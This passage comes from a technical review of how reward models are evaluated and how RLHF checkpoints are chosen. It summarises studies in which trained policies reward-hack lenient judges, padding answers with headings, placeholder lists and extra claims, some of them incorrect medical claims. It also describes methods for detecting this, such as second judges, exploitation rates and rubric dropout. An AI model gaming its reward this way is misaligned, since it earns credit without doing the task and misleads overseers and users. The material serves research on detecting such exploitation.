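| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.78 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.57 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.52 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.77 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 0.72 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 0.84 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.56 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 59.3% | 0.68 | 1172 |

Llama scored 1178 before this training. Four of the nine policies ended slightly below that, though the differences are within each score's margin of error of about 10 points. The full range is also narrow, since a 44-point lead means winning about 56% of votes.

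Accuracy on human votes was the best predictor of the Arena score. The two most popular policies were trained with the two most accurate reward models, but below them the two rankings differ. OffsetBias was less accurate than Skywork-Llama, yet the policy trained with it scored 24 points higher. Tau over the 20 models had almost no correlation with the Arena score, and RewardBench scores correlated negatively with it. All nine reward models scored high on RewardBench, which left little variation to correlate with the Arena score. Some developers may also have tuned their models to the benchmark, a possibility Malik and colleagues also raise.

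Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the Arena scores. With nine policies, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also compared many measures on many subsets of prompts, and the best result from a large set of comparisons usually looks better than it is.

They found that a reward model's accuracy on the kinds of prompt it handled less well predicted the result better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area during training, however good the reward model is elsewhere.

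Human votes are not a neutral standard either, and some of a reward model's agreement with them may come from favoring the same styles. Nemotron-340B had the highest accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer won (62.7%), yet its policy came last. One case proves little, but adjusting the Arena scores for style slightly lowered their correlation with accuracy on human votes and didn't change their correlation with accuracy on the program-marked answers.

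DPO is also a mild test of a reward model. The starting model writes all the answers before training begins, so training never rewards the policy for new answers that exploit the reward model's errors. The researchers acknowledge that PPO might be more prone to overoptimization and might need a reward model with different qualities.

### Good for picking answers, poor for training

Malik and colleagues tested the same kind of benchmark score in two uses. For best-of-n, they had the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT write 16 answers to each prompt from seven test sets. Each of 113 reward models picked one answer per prompt, and the researchers graded the picks. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of its picks was 0.87. The researchers had also tried stronger language models, but those got too many of the 16 answers right for the choice to matter much.

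The same Tulu model was trained with PPO separately using each of 17 of the reward models. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Seven of the 17 results show the pattern. The last two columns use different sets of tasks, so scores can be compared only within each column.

| Reward model started from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
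| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B RL | Skywork and Tulu | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu only | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu only | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with flipped labels | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

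The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best at picking answers, but it improved the policy by only 0.4 points. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 17 points lower on the benchmark. Among the nine reward models from the Tulu line trained on Tulu data with unflipped labels, benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the trained policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Benchmark scores below 49.8 did identify reward models that train bad policies.

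Malik and colleagues attribute the poor results at the top of the table to reward models that started from a different line of models than the policy or learned from different prompts than those in the PPO run. The mismatch can be slight, since Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a base model. Weakening the KL penalty didn't close the gap, and four other benchmark scores showed the same pattern. The researchers advise developers to train their own reward model using the recipe of a high-scoring one, instead of using the published model.

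For each reward model, these PPO figures come from the best intermediate checkpoint across runs with various hyperparameters. They therefore show what a reward model can achieve when researchers choose the checkpoint using nine sets of task scores. If the developer had to rely on the reward score to choose, the differences between reward models might well be larger and the policies worse.

The same study found that reward models slightly favor answers from the language model they were built on. Its reward models ranked answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Those built on Tulu ranked Tulu's answers higher than the reward models built on Llama or Qwen did, and the other two groups showed the same tendency toward their own families. This preference would help all checkpoints from a single run about equally, but it could affect comparisons between policies built on different base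 models.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

A reward model can put every pair in the right order and still be a bad choice for training. Razin and colleagues attribute this to low reward variance, which means that the scores differ little among the answers the policy is likely to write to a given prompt. Small gaps between scores slow learning, but accuracy doesn't measure them because it depends only on the order of the scores.

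For example, suppose a policy writes a good answer half the time and a mediocre one half the time, and almost never writes a terrible one. Two reward models score the answers on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Answer | Chance of being written | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | about 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mediocre | about 50% | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Terrible | almost 0 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

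Reward model A orders all three pairs correctly, while reward model B gets one wrong because it scores the terrible answer above the mediocre one. But the variance of the scores over the answers the policy writes is 0.0001 for A and 0.25 for B.

In the basic form of policy training, the push toward the good answer is p(1 − p) times the gap in score, where p is the good answer's current probability. When p is 0.5, the push is 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005 with reward model A and 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 with reward model B. At the same learning rate, the policy needs about 50 times as many steps to learn from A as from B. B's mistake does no harm as long as the policy doesn't write terrible answers.

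Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. The time the policy needs to improve by a given amount grows at least as fast as 1 divided by the cube root of the reward variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum tenfold. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one, and that the best reward model for one policy can be a bad one for another. The last two proofs use a simplified policy that stores a separate number for every possible answer.

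They tested the theory by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, to define true quality. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences and made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The sixth was therefore perfectly accurate, but its reward variance was only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the other five. Training with it improved true quality much more slowly than training with the less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imperfect reward models worked better than ArmoRM itself.

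After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true quality. Accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28, partly because of the deliberately flattened reward model. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, at 0.94. Accuracy mattered more with longer training. Policies trained on an imperfect reward model stopped improving sooner, and some got worse.

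A test on the policy's own answers is more revealing when the reward models have learned from different kinds of answers. In this experiment, the reward model that had learned only from other models' answers was right on 76% of pairs from such models but on only 59% of pairs from the policy. Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind worked poorly for training a policy and tended to cause reward hacking. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent benefit from testing on answers from the model they were going to optimize, probably because their reward models differed only in random label noise, which lowers accuracy on answers from any source.

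In a further test with four public reward models and several policies, the least accurate reward model's scores had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest rise in reward, but not the largest rise in true quality. A developer who compared runs by their rise in reward would therefore have chosen the least accurate model, even with all the scores on a common scale.

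A reward model's ability to rank answers is therefore separate from its ability to train a policy. Reward model A in the example trains a policy very slowly, yet it would count wins between two versions of the policy perfectly, because a win depends only on which answer scores higher. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is also always the best possible one for best-of-n. The quality of the trained policy therefore doesn't prove whether the reward model ranks well or badly.

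### From pairs of answers to whole systems

The most direct evidence on ranking comes from studies in which an evaluator ranks a set of finished language models. In Gera and colleagues' comparison, a small reward model did this almost as well as the best language-model judge. Frick and colleagues measured both accuracy and tau on the same votes, and the two measures often gave different results.

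The 20 language models form 190 pairs. Skywork-Gemma-27B had the lowest accuracy of the nine reward models in the vote but misordered the fewest pairs, 15. InternLM2-7B was more than five points more accurate on individual answers but misordered 41. Each language model appears in about 1,600 comparisons, so random errors mostly cancel out, while a consistent bias for or against one language model remains. The rule that prefers longer answers misordered 67 pairs, even though it was more accurate than Skywork-Gemma.

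The best language-model judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, got nine pairs wrong, which gives a tau of 0.91. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 11 wrong with one set of instructions and 27 wrong with another, so prompt wording could matter more than the choice between a reward model and a general language model. Newer judges don't always score higher. The five that *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* tested in 2026 had a median tau of 0.67, though on a different and smaller set of systems.

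*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) explains when an imperfect judge can still produce the right ranking. If answers are simply good or bad, it is enough for the judge to treat every system the same way. Suppose a judge passes 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. A system with 60% good answers gets a pass rate of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60%, and one with 50% good answers gets 55%. The judge halves the gap between the two systems but ranks them correctly.

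With three or more levels of quality, a judge that treats every system the same way is no longer guaranteed to rank them correctly. Suppose the true marks are 0, 1 and 2, and the judge scores the 0s and 2s correctly but gives every middling answer 1.5. A system that writes only middling answers has a true average of 1.0, but the judge gives it 1.5. Another system writes 60% top answers and 40% bottom ones, so its true average and the judge's average are both 1.2. The judge ranks the first system higher, although the second has the higher true average.

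Training against the judge removes the consistent error rates that keep the ranking correct when answers are either good or bad. Suppose the system with 50% good answers learns to write bad answers that the judge passes 60% of the time instead of 30%. Its pass rate rises to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70%, and it overtakes the better system without writing any more good answers.

In Gera's and Frick's comparisons, developers had trained few, if any, of the systems against the evaluators being tested, and the systems differed from one another more than checkpoints do. The tau values are therefore best read as an upper limit on how well the same reward models would rank checkpoints of a model trained against them.

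A reward model with a high tau can still fail to improve a policy. Skywork-Gemma-27B ranked the 20 outside models better than any of the other eight reward models did, but users liked the policy it trained no more than the original Llama. Frick and colleagues don't report how Skywork-Gemma-27B would have scored the trained policy and the original. It would probably have ranked the trained policy higher, because the training pairs came from its own scores.

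## Comparing training checkpoints with a second, stronger judge

Benchmark scores describe a reward model before training starts, but its ranking of checkpoints goes wrong during training. A developer can look for the point where this happens by having a stronger judge grade a sample of answers from every checkpoint and comparing those grades with the reward model's scores. Two 2026 studies, both with authors at the data company Scale AI, did this over whole training runs.

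### The procedure

1. Before training, set aside several hundred prompts that the policy will never train on. Fix the grading instructions and the settings for generating answers.
2. Save a checkpoint at regular intervals during training, for example every 20 steps, and keep a copy of the starting model.
3. Have every checkpoint answer all the prompts.
4. Have the training judge grade the answers. Have a strong judge from another model family grade the same answers under the same instructions.
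5. Average each judge's scores for each checkpoint, and plot both averages against the training step.
6. Keep the checkpoint with the highest average from the strong judge. This average is the reference score.

If the judges graded different answers or used different instructions, a gap between their curves could arise because one judge happened to get better answers or had a stricter rubric. The strong judge should come from a different model family because related models are more likely to make the same mistakes.

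The strong judge's curve is enough to choose a checkpoint, but the training judge's curve helps explain the choice. If both level off, the policy has probably learned what it can from this reward. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the strong judge's fall, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge. The highest point on a noisy curve is partly due to luck, so the checkpoints on either side of it may be just as good.

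### What diverging curves prove

Suppose each judge's average is the true quality of the answers plus a bias that never changes:

training judge's score = quality + c

strong judge's score = quality + d

The scores then differ by c − d at every checkpoint. Both curves rise and fall with quality, however harsh or generous the judges are. If one curve rises while the other falls, at least one judge's bias must have changed during the run.

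The size of the gap is harder to interpret. If the strong judge's score rises only half a point for each point of quality, the gap widens as the answers improve, even though neither judge is being exploited. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, therefore draw no conclusion from the gap's size and look for the point where the two judges' score curves start to diverge.

Diverging curves still don't reveal whose bias changed. In this invented example, the same two sets of scores fit two opposite explanations:

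| Checkpoint | Training judge | Strong judge | Quality if the training judge became too generous | Quality if the strong judge became too harsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 70 | 45 | 50 | 50 |
| Middle | 80 | 55 | 60 | 60 |
| Late | 85 | 45 | 50 | 65 |

The procedure would pick the middle checkpoint in either of two possible cases, but that checkpoint is the best only in the first. In the first case, the policy has learned to fill its answers with headings, and the training judge scores them too high. The training judge's bias grows from +20 to +35 while the strong judge's stays at −5. In the second case, the headings are useful, but the strong judge scores them too low. The strong judge's bias goes from −5 to −20 while the training judge's stays at +20, and the late checkpoint is the best.

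Deciding between such explanations requires reading the answers or finding other evidence. Yang and colleagues found that late in training, their policy wrote mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all its answers to science questions hit the length limit. Those answers are unlikely to be improvements that the strong judge scored too low.

### Two training judges and a committee

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used three strong judges instead of one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The training judge marked every criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the total weight of the met criteria divided by the total weight of all criteria.

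Each subject had two training runs that differed only in the training judge. The weaker judge was GPT-4o-mini and the stronger was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. The judge committee consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and played no part in the reward. On answers from the untrained policy, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the committee's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and most of its errors were giving credit that the committee denied. In science, it made this error on 19.8% of criteria and the opposite error on 4.4%.

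Every 25 steps, the researchers graded the policy's answers to 300 held-out prompts per subject. In the runs with GPT-4o-mini, the training judge's score rose steeply, while the committee's score rose much less and then levelled off. In the runs with GPT-OSS-120B, the two scores stayed close together.

The researchers also tested the medical checkpoints on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. A different model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers. All scores in the table are percentages of the available rubric points.

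| Step | Committee's score, GPT-4o-mini run | HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini run | HealthBench, GPT-OSS-120B run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.6 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 33.2 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 36.5 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 250 | 37.9 | 29.1 | 30.7 |
| 300 | 36.9 | 28.2 | 31.7 |
| 350 | 37.9 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 400 | 36.5 | 28.0 | 31.3 |
| 450 | 36.0 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, it peaked at step 350 and then stayed roughly flat. The committee's score for the GPT-4o-mini run was about the same at steps 250 and 350, so little can be concluded from the exact step at which the committee's score peaked.

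In all four runs, the training judge's score peaked at the last checkpoint or within one evaluation of it. A developer who relied on that score would have kept a checkpoint at or near the end of each run, which was nearly the right choice with GPT-OSS-120B but the wrong one with GPT-4o-mini.

The mistake lowered the committee's score only slightly in these runs. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini on policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Across the three sizes, the checkpoint chosen by the training judge scored between 0.45 and 1.81 points below the best checkpoint on the committee's score. The choice of training judge mattered more. On HealthBench, the best checkpoint from the GPT-OSS-120B run beat the best one from the GPT-4o-mini run by 2.6 points.

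### Measuring undeserved credit

A rising training score can contain real improvement and exploitation at once. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues look only at the credit that the policy has just gained. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge marks it as met at this checkpoint but did not at the previous one, 25 steps earlier. The new credit is incorrect if all three committee members reject it. With w for a criterion's weight,

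exploitation rate = (sum of w over incorrect new credits) / (sum of w over all new credits).

Suppose the training judge newly credits three criteria, with weights of 5, 3 and 2. All three committee members reject the criterion with weight 3, but only two reject the one with weight 2. Only a unanimous rejection counts, so the rate is 3/10, or 30%. A fourth criterion that the judge wrongly credited at both checkpoints would not enter the sum, because the policy gained nothing from it in this period.

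With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end of the medical run, nearly two thirds of the policy's new reward came from criteria that every committee member judged unmet. With larger policies, the rate also started near 39% and rose about 25 points, so the problem isn't confined to very small models. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

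The rise in this rate is more informative than its level. Even at the first checkpoint, when the policy had hardly trained, 39% of the new medical credit was incorrect, and much of that must come from GPT-4o-mini's usual tendency to give credit too easily. The rate is the incorrect share of new credit, so it can rise because incorrect credits become more common or because correct ones become rarer. Either way, a further gain in reward reflects less real improvement than before.

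Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why the training judge was wrong in each of 53,447 cases where it wrongly gave credit, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several requirements and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the training judge credited something that the answer never stated, such as a missing reason for a recommendation. In 29%, it accepted a related claim, or a mere mention of the topic, in place of the exact claim. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker training judge, made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

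The rate is only as reliable as the committee. The researchers compared each judge with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement from 0 to 100 that gives passes and fails equal weight. The committee's unanimous verdicts scored just over 80 in both subjects, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 and 75. The committee therefore agreed with the experts more than GPT-4o-mini did, but not clearly more than GPT-OSS-120B did. Some of the 15 to 28% of "incorrect" credits in the GPT-OSS-120B runs may be the committee's own errors. The experts also graded answers from older GPT-4 models, which had not been trained against any of these judges. The researchers trained each configuration only once, so it is unknown how much the curves would vary between runs.

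### A cheaper signal from the policy's own probabilities

Using three frontier models to grade hundreds of answers at every checkpoint costs money, and some developers can't use those models at all. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a substitute, the self-internalization gap, that requires no second judge. It compares what the policy writes when it can see the rubric with what it would write without seeing it.

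At each checkpoint, the researchers put the rubric into the policy's instructions and had it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then used the same policy to compute how probable those answers were with the rubric in view and without it. The gap is

average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it.

For example, suppose the answers have an average log-probability of −0.6 per token with the rubric and −1.1 without it, a gap of −0.5. At a later checkpoint the averages are −0.6 and −0.8, so the gap has narrowed to −0.2. The policy has become more likely to write, without seeing the rubric, the kind of answer it writes when it sees it. With its sign reversed, the gap estimates the per-token KL divergence between the policy's answers with and without the rubric.

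The comparison makes sense only if the answers written with the rubric stay good throughout the run, and in these experiments they did. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the committee scored these answers between 75% and 83% at every checkpoint tested, while the policy's ordinary answers never got above 38%. Even the untrained model scored 75% when it could read the criteria. The rubric-guided answers were therefore a nearly fixed target. The policy moved toward that target as long as it was learning to meet the criteria, and stopped getting closer or moved away when it began to earn credit in other ways.

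Within each of the four main runs, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the committee's score. Any two measures that both rise for most of a run will correlate strongly, so a stricter test is whether the gap is narrowest at the step where the committee's score peaks. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, the two steps matched for the 7B and 14B policies (steps 250 and 200), but for the 32B policy the gap was narrowest 75 steps before the peak. Choosing a checkpoint by the gap lowered the committee's score by at most 0.13 points from its peak.

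The method requires 3,000 answers per checkpoint, though the policy generates and scores them itself. It also requires access to the policy's probabilities. Because it needs a rubric for every prompt, it can't check a reward model that has no written criteria. It measures only progress toward satisfying the rubric, whether or not the rubric describes a good answer.

### When the rubric leaves something out

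That last limit turned out to be serious. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the final medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, from the run in which the training judge and the committee agreed well. The same three committee models rated its answers against the untrained model's on 500 prompts. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they rated the answers without it.

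On a scale of 1 to 7, the ratings without the rubric changed as follows:

| | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain the disagreement. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a particular fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors and other faults. The facts a good answer should include are easy to list, but nobody can list everything that might be false, irrelevant or badly explained. During training, the share of the first kind of criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of the second kind fell from 52% to 50%. Its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more claims, including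 more incorrect ones.

A strong judge can't correct this if the developer asks it the same question. Suppose a rubric has four equally weighted criteria: name the condition, list three symptoms, give the usual treatment, and advise seeing a doctor. One answer is accurate but meets only three of them, while another meets all four but adds a dangerous dose. The rubric doesn't mention doses, so a flawless judge, or a committee of them, would give the accurate answer 75% and the dangerous one 100%.

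HealthBench has the same problem because it also consists of rubrics. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B gained about ten points on HealthBench. Over the same training, the committee models' average overall rating of its answers to HealthBench prompts, given without the rubric, fell from 4.64 to 4.41. This drop was smaller than on the other prompts, perhaps because HealthBench gives 22.5% of its weight to avoiding faults.

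The judges without a rubric were told to count false claims, to rate a short, accurate answer above a long one with several errors, and to rate conciseness among other qualities. Different instructions might have narrowed the 78.4% majority. Still, in a medical answer, the fall in factual correctness is hard to dismiss as a matter of taste. A developer who trains on rubrics can add a third curve to the procedure by having the strong judge, without the rubric, compare each checkpoint with the starting model. The checkpoint with the best rubric score is a doubtful choice if it loses that comparison.

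### A larger decline on unfamiliar prompts

Yang and colleagues found a much steeper fall in the reference score than the committee did. They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the strong judge. Every 20 steps, both judges graded the policy on 1,000 hard HealthBench prompts for medicine and 368 research questions for science, all from outside the training collection. The rubrics for these prompts shared no criteria with the training rubrics.

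In the medical run with the 8B model, both judges' scores rose at first. The strong judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In science, the strong judge's score fell from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600.

All six combinations of model size and subject showed a drop. The table gives the strong judge's scores in percent.

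| Policy | Medicine, peak | Medicine, average over steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |

The highest of 30 scores will exceed an average even if the policy isn't changing, so differences of two or three points could be partly noise, but the differences of 16 to 22 points in science are too large for noise to explain.

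At step 600, when the two judges disagreed, GPT-4o-mini was also almost always the more lenient one. For the 8B medical policy, it gave credit that the strong judge denied on 41.5% of the criteria, and denied credit that the strong judge gave on 2.5%. In science, the figures were 43.4% and 0.1%.

The study's main aim was to make the reward harder to exploit. Its method, rubric dropout, removes a random part of each rubric from the reward at every training step, so the policy can't rely on any one criterion. Removing about half the criteria raised the 8B model's average score from the strong judge over steps 400 to 600 by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. It hardly changed the peak scores, which were 31.5% and 69.8% with dropout, so most of the benefit went to developers who train for too long. In science, the standard run's best checkpoint scored 17 points above that run's late average,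 so keeping it would have helped more than twice as much as dropout did.

The strong judge was also useful for comparing training settings. Yang and colleagues trained the 8B medical policy with no dropout, with five different dropout fractions, and with an alternative method that gives more weight to some criteria. The average training reward over steps 400 to 600 was nearly the same in all seven runs, between 97.3% and 98.0%, and was highest without dropout. The strong judge's averages ranged from 27.0% to 30.1% and were highest when dropout removed about half the criteria. A developer who chose by training reward would therefore have trained without dropout. Each setting had only one run, however, so the ranking of settings with similar scores is uncertain.

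The two studies are not fully independent, because they share an author, a source of rubrics and GPT-4o-mini as a training judge, and both use small Qwen policies. In both, a weak training judge's score fails to show when to stop training. The loss from using the last checkpoint instead of an earlier one differs between them, ranging from under two points to more than twenty.

### What the second judge costs

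Yang and colleagues paid 20 times as much per input token for the strong judge as for GPT-4o-mini, and 25 times as much per output token. Each call grades one answer against its whole rubric, so the number of calls equals the number of answers.

Their science collection had 29,418 training prompts, and the policy wrote 16 answers to a prompt each time it came up. In 600 steps the run went through the collection about 1.3 times. Grading every answer therefore took about

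29,418 × 1.3 × 16 = 612,000 calls.

For the periodic check, the policy answered 703 research questions at each of 30 checkpoints, before the researchers removed those that also occurred in the training data. That takes

703 × 30 = 21,090 calls

for each judge. With the 1,000 medical prompts it takes 30,000.

If a strong call costs 20 times as much as a cheap one, the 21,090 strong calls cost as much as about 422,000 cheap ones. The check then adds roughly 70% to the grading bill, whereas training on the strong judge's scores would multiply the bill by 20. The actual increase was probably smaller than 70%, because the evaluation rubrics averaged about 7 criteria and the training rubrics about 27. The expense is still noticeable, and some developers choose checkpoints without a second judge.

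### Choosing by the training reward on new questions

The most obvious shortcut is to use new prompts but keep the old judge. Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *PRAGREST*, where they trained language models to understand implied meaning, such as the request behind "I want to wear that blue shirt, but it is very creased." The model wrote its own training questions and reference answers. The judge, an untrained copy of the same model, read the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and assessed whether the policy's answer was right. An answer earned the correctness reward if the judge's probability of "yes" exceeded its probability of "no" by more than 0.8.

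Park and colleagues saved a checkpoint after every update and tested them all on up to 600 new questions that the model had also written. They used the same judge and threshold as in training. They selected the checkpoint with the most accepted answers, choosing the later one if there was a tie. The researchers acknowledge that this measure is the training reward on held-out data.

The rule prevents researchers from picking a checkpoint by its results on the final test, and it penalizes a policy that has only memorized its training questions. But it can't detect a policy that exploits the judge, because a phrasing that gets wrong answers past the judge will work on new questions as well. In the studies by Mahmoud's and Yang's groups, GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising on held-out prompts after the strong judges' scores had stopped rising.

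The judge in this experiment wasn't especially accurate. In a check of 100 answers, it agreed with human labels on 80%, and about 22% of the answers it accepted were wrong according to people. The tie rule adds to the risk. Park and colleagues consider the later checkpoint more conservative because it has learned more from the training signal, but the earlier checkpoint is safer once a policy has begun to exploit its judge.

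The chosen checkpoints still beat the original 8B and 14B models by an average of about 5.4 and 5.5 points on three outside tests with known answers. Serious exploitation is therefore unlikely, especially since the judge could see a reference answer, the training penalized drift from the starting policy, and the run had fewer than 100 updates. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, HealthBench scores didn't start falling until after step 200. The gains show that the rule found a good checkpoint, but not necessarily the best one.

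Another method does not even need held-out questions. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) ranks checkpoints using the training log. For each checkpoint, the method selects the questions from the preceding steps on which the policy was least certain, meaning that it gave its own answers a low average probability per token. The checkpoint's score is its average reward on those questions. The reasoning is that most checkpoints do well on easy questions, so the hard ones separate them better.

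In the main experiments, a window of 100 steps with eight questions each contains 800 questions. For one model, the researchers calculated the score from only the least certain 3%, or 24 questions. They trained three models of up to a billion parameters on three sets of maths problems and tested the selected checkpoints on four other sets. This gave 12 comparisons for each training set, and their method was best or tied for best in 6, 9 and 5 of them. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between repeated runs. The researchers also chose the percentage of questions based on results on MATH-500, one of the four test sets.

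The greater difficulty is that these were maths problems with known solutions, so a high reward nearly always meant a correct answer. With a fallible judge, the average would include the judge's mistakes, and Lyu and colleagues saw policies exploit their judges on hard problems. A checkpoint that had just learned to exploit the judge could get the highest score.

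## Choosing hyperparameters and model versions on a limited evaluation budget

A project with 20 runs and ten checkpoints per run has 200 candidates, and grading them all on 1,000 prompts would take 200,000 verdicts from a strong judge. Few developers will pay for that at every stage. They need to know which choices they can safely base on the reward model's scores, and how many trusted judgments they need for the rest.

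### Settings that always look better with more optimization

Choosing the KL penalty weight λ by reward score favours the smallest value tried, however good the reward model is, because a weaker penalty lets training accept more divergence in exchange for more reward. Suppose training can reach two policies, one with a reward of 5 and a divergence of 100, the other with a reward of 4 and a divergence of 20. With λ = 0.02, their totals are 5 − 2 = 3.0 and 4 − 0.4 = 3.6, so training settles on the second. With λ = 0.01, the totals are 4.0 and 3.8, so training settles on the first, which has the higher reward.

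The switch can't go the other way. Let R and K be the reward and divergence of the best policy under a weak penalty λ, and R′ and K′ those of the best policy under a stronger penalty λ′. Each policy is the best under its own penalty, so

R − λK ≥ R′ − λK′ and R′ − λ′K′ ≥ R − λ′K.

Adding the two inequalities gives (λ′ − λ)(K − K′) ≥ 0, so K ≥ K′. The first inequality then gives R ≥ R′. Real training stops short of the exact optimum, so exceptions occur, but they aren't evidence about quality. Comparing rewards after subtracting the penalty doesn't help either, because a smaller λ raises that total for every policy.

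Training length has the same problem when the reward keeps rising after quality has peaked. So does n in best-of-n sampling. The winning score never falls as n grows, because an extra answer either beats the current best score or changes nothing. Even if the scores were pure noise, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average winning score would be 1.03 for n = 4, 1.77 for n = 16 and 2.51 for n = 100. To choose n, a developer needs another evaluator to grade the answers that the reward model picked at each value.

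That evaluator should be good at comparing answers to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) warns that a judge can be adequate for ranking whole models and still choose badly within a prompt. Suppose two answers to an easy prompt deserve scores of 9 and 8, and two answers to a hard prompt deserve 4 and 3. A judge that scores them 8, 9, 3 and 4 picks the worse answer both times, yet its scores have a correlation of 0.92 with the deserved ones because it scores the easy prompt's answers higher.

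Runs trained on different reward models are even harder to compare, because their rewards are not on a common scale. Scoring both policies with one of the two reward models provides a common scale but favours the policy that was trained on that model.

Grading criteria that change during a project cause a similar problem. *From Weak Task Specifications to Scientific Extraction Agents* (2026) describes a system that extracts records from scientific documents and is trained with a rubric that changes between rounds. Its developers rescore every saved version on held-out documents under the last round's rubric. This makes the scores comparable, but it may unfairly favor the last version, because only the last round optimized against exactly that rubric.

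### Screening cheaply and paying for the close calls

The reward model is still useful for rejecting candidates. A run whose reward never rises above the starting policy's has probably failed to learn, and a sudden collapse in reward usually means training became unstable. Low scores are more trustworthy than high ones because training favours answers that the reward model overrates.

The cutoff should therefore be a minimum score. Keeping only the top scorers is riskier, because the runs that exploited the reward model are likely to be among them. A sensible shortlist draws from the runs above the minimum and covers a range of training lengths and KL divergences, since the reward score doesn't show where quality peaked.

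A staged selection might look like this, using the prices quoted earlier of a cent for a language model's verdict and a dollar for a human one:

| Evaluator | Candidates | Judgments | Cost of judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 200 checkpoints | 200 × 500 prompts = 100,000 | Very low |
| Strong judge | 20 on the shortlist | 20 × 1,000 prompts = 20,000 | $200 |
| People | 2 finalists | 780 comparisons | $780 |

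Having people compare each of 200 checkpoints with a common opponent 780 times would cost $156,000 at a dollar per comparison. Qualified experts cost much more per comparison, which makes the early stages more valuable.

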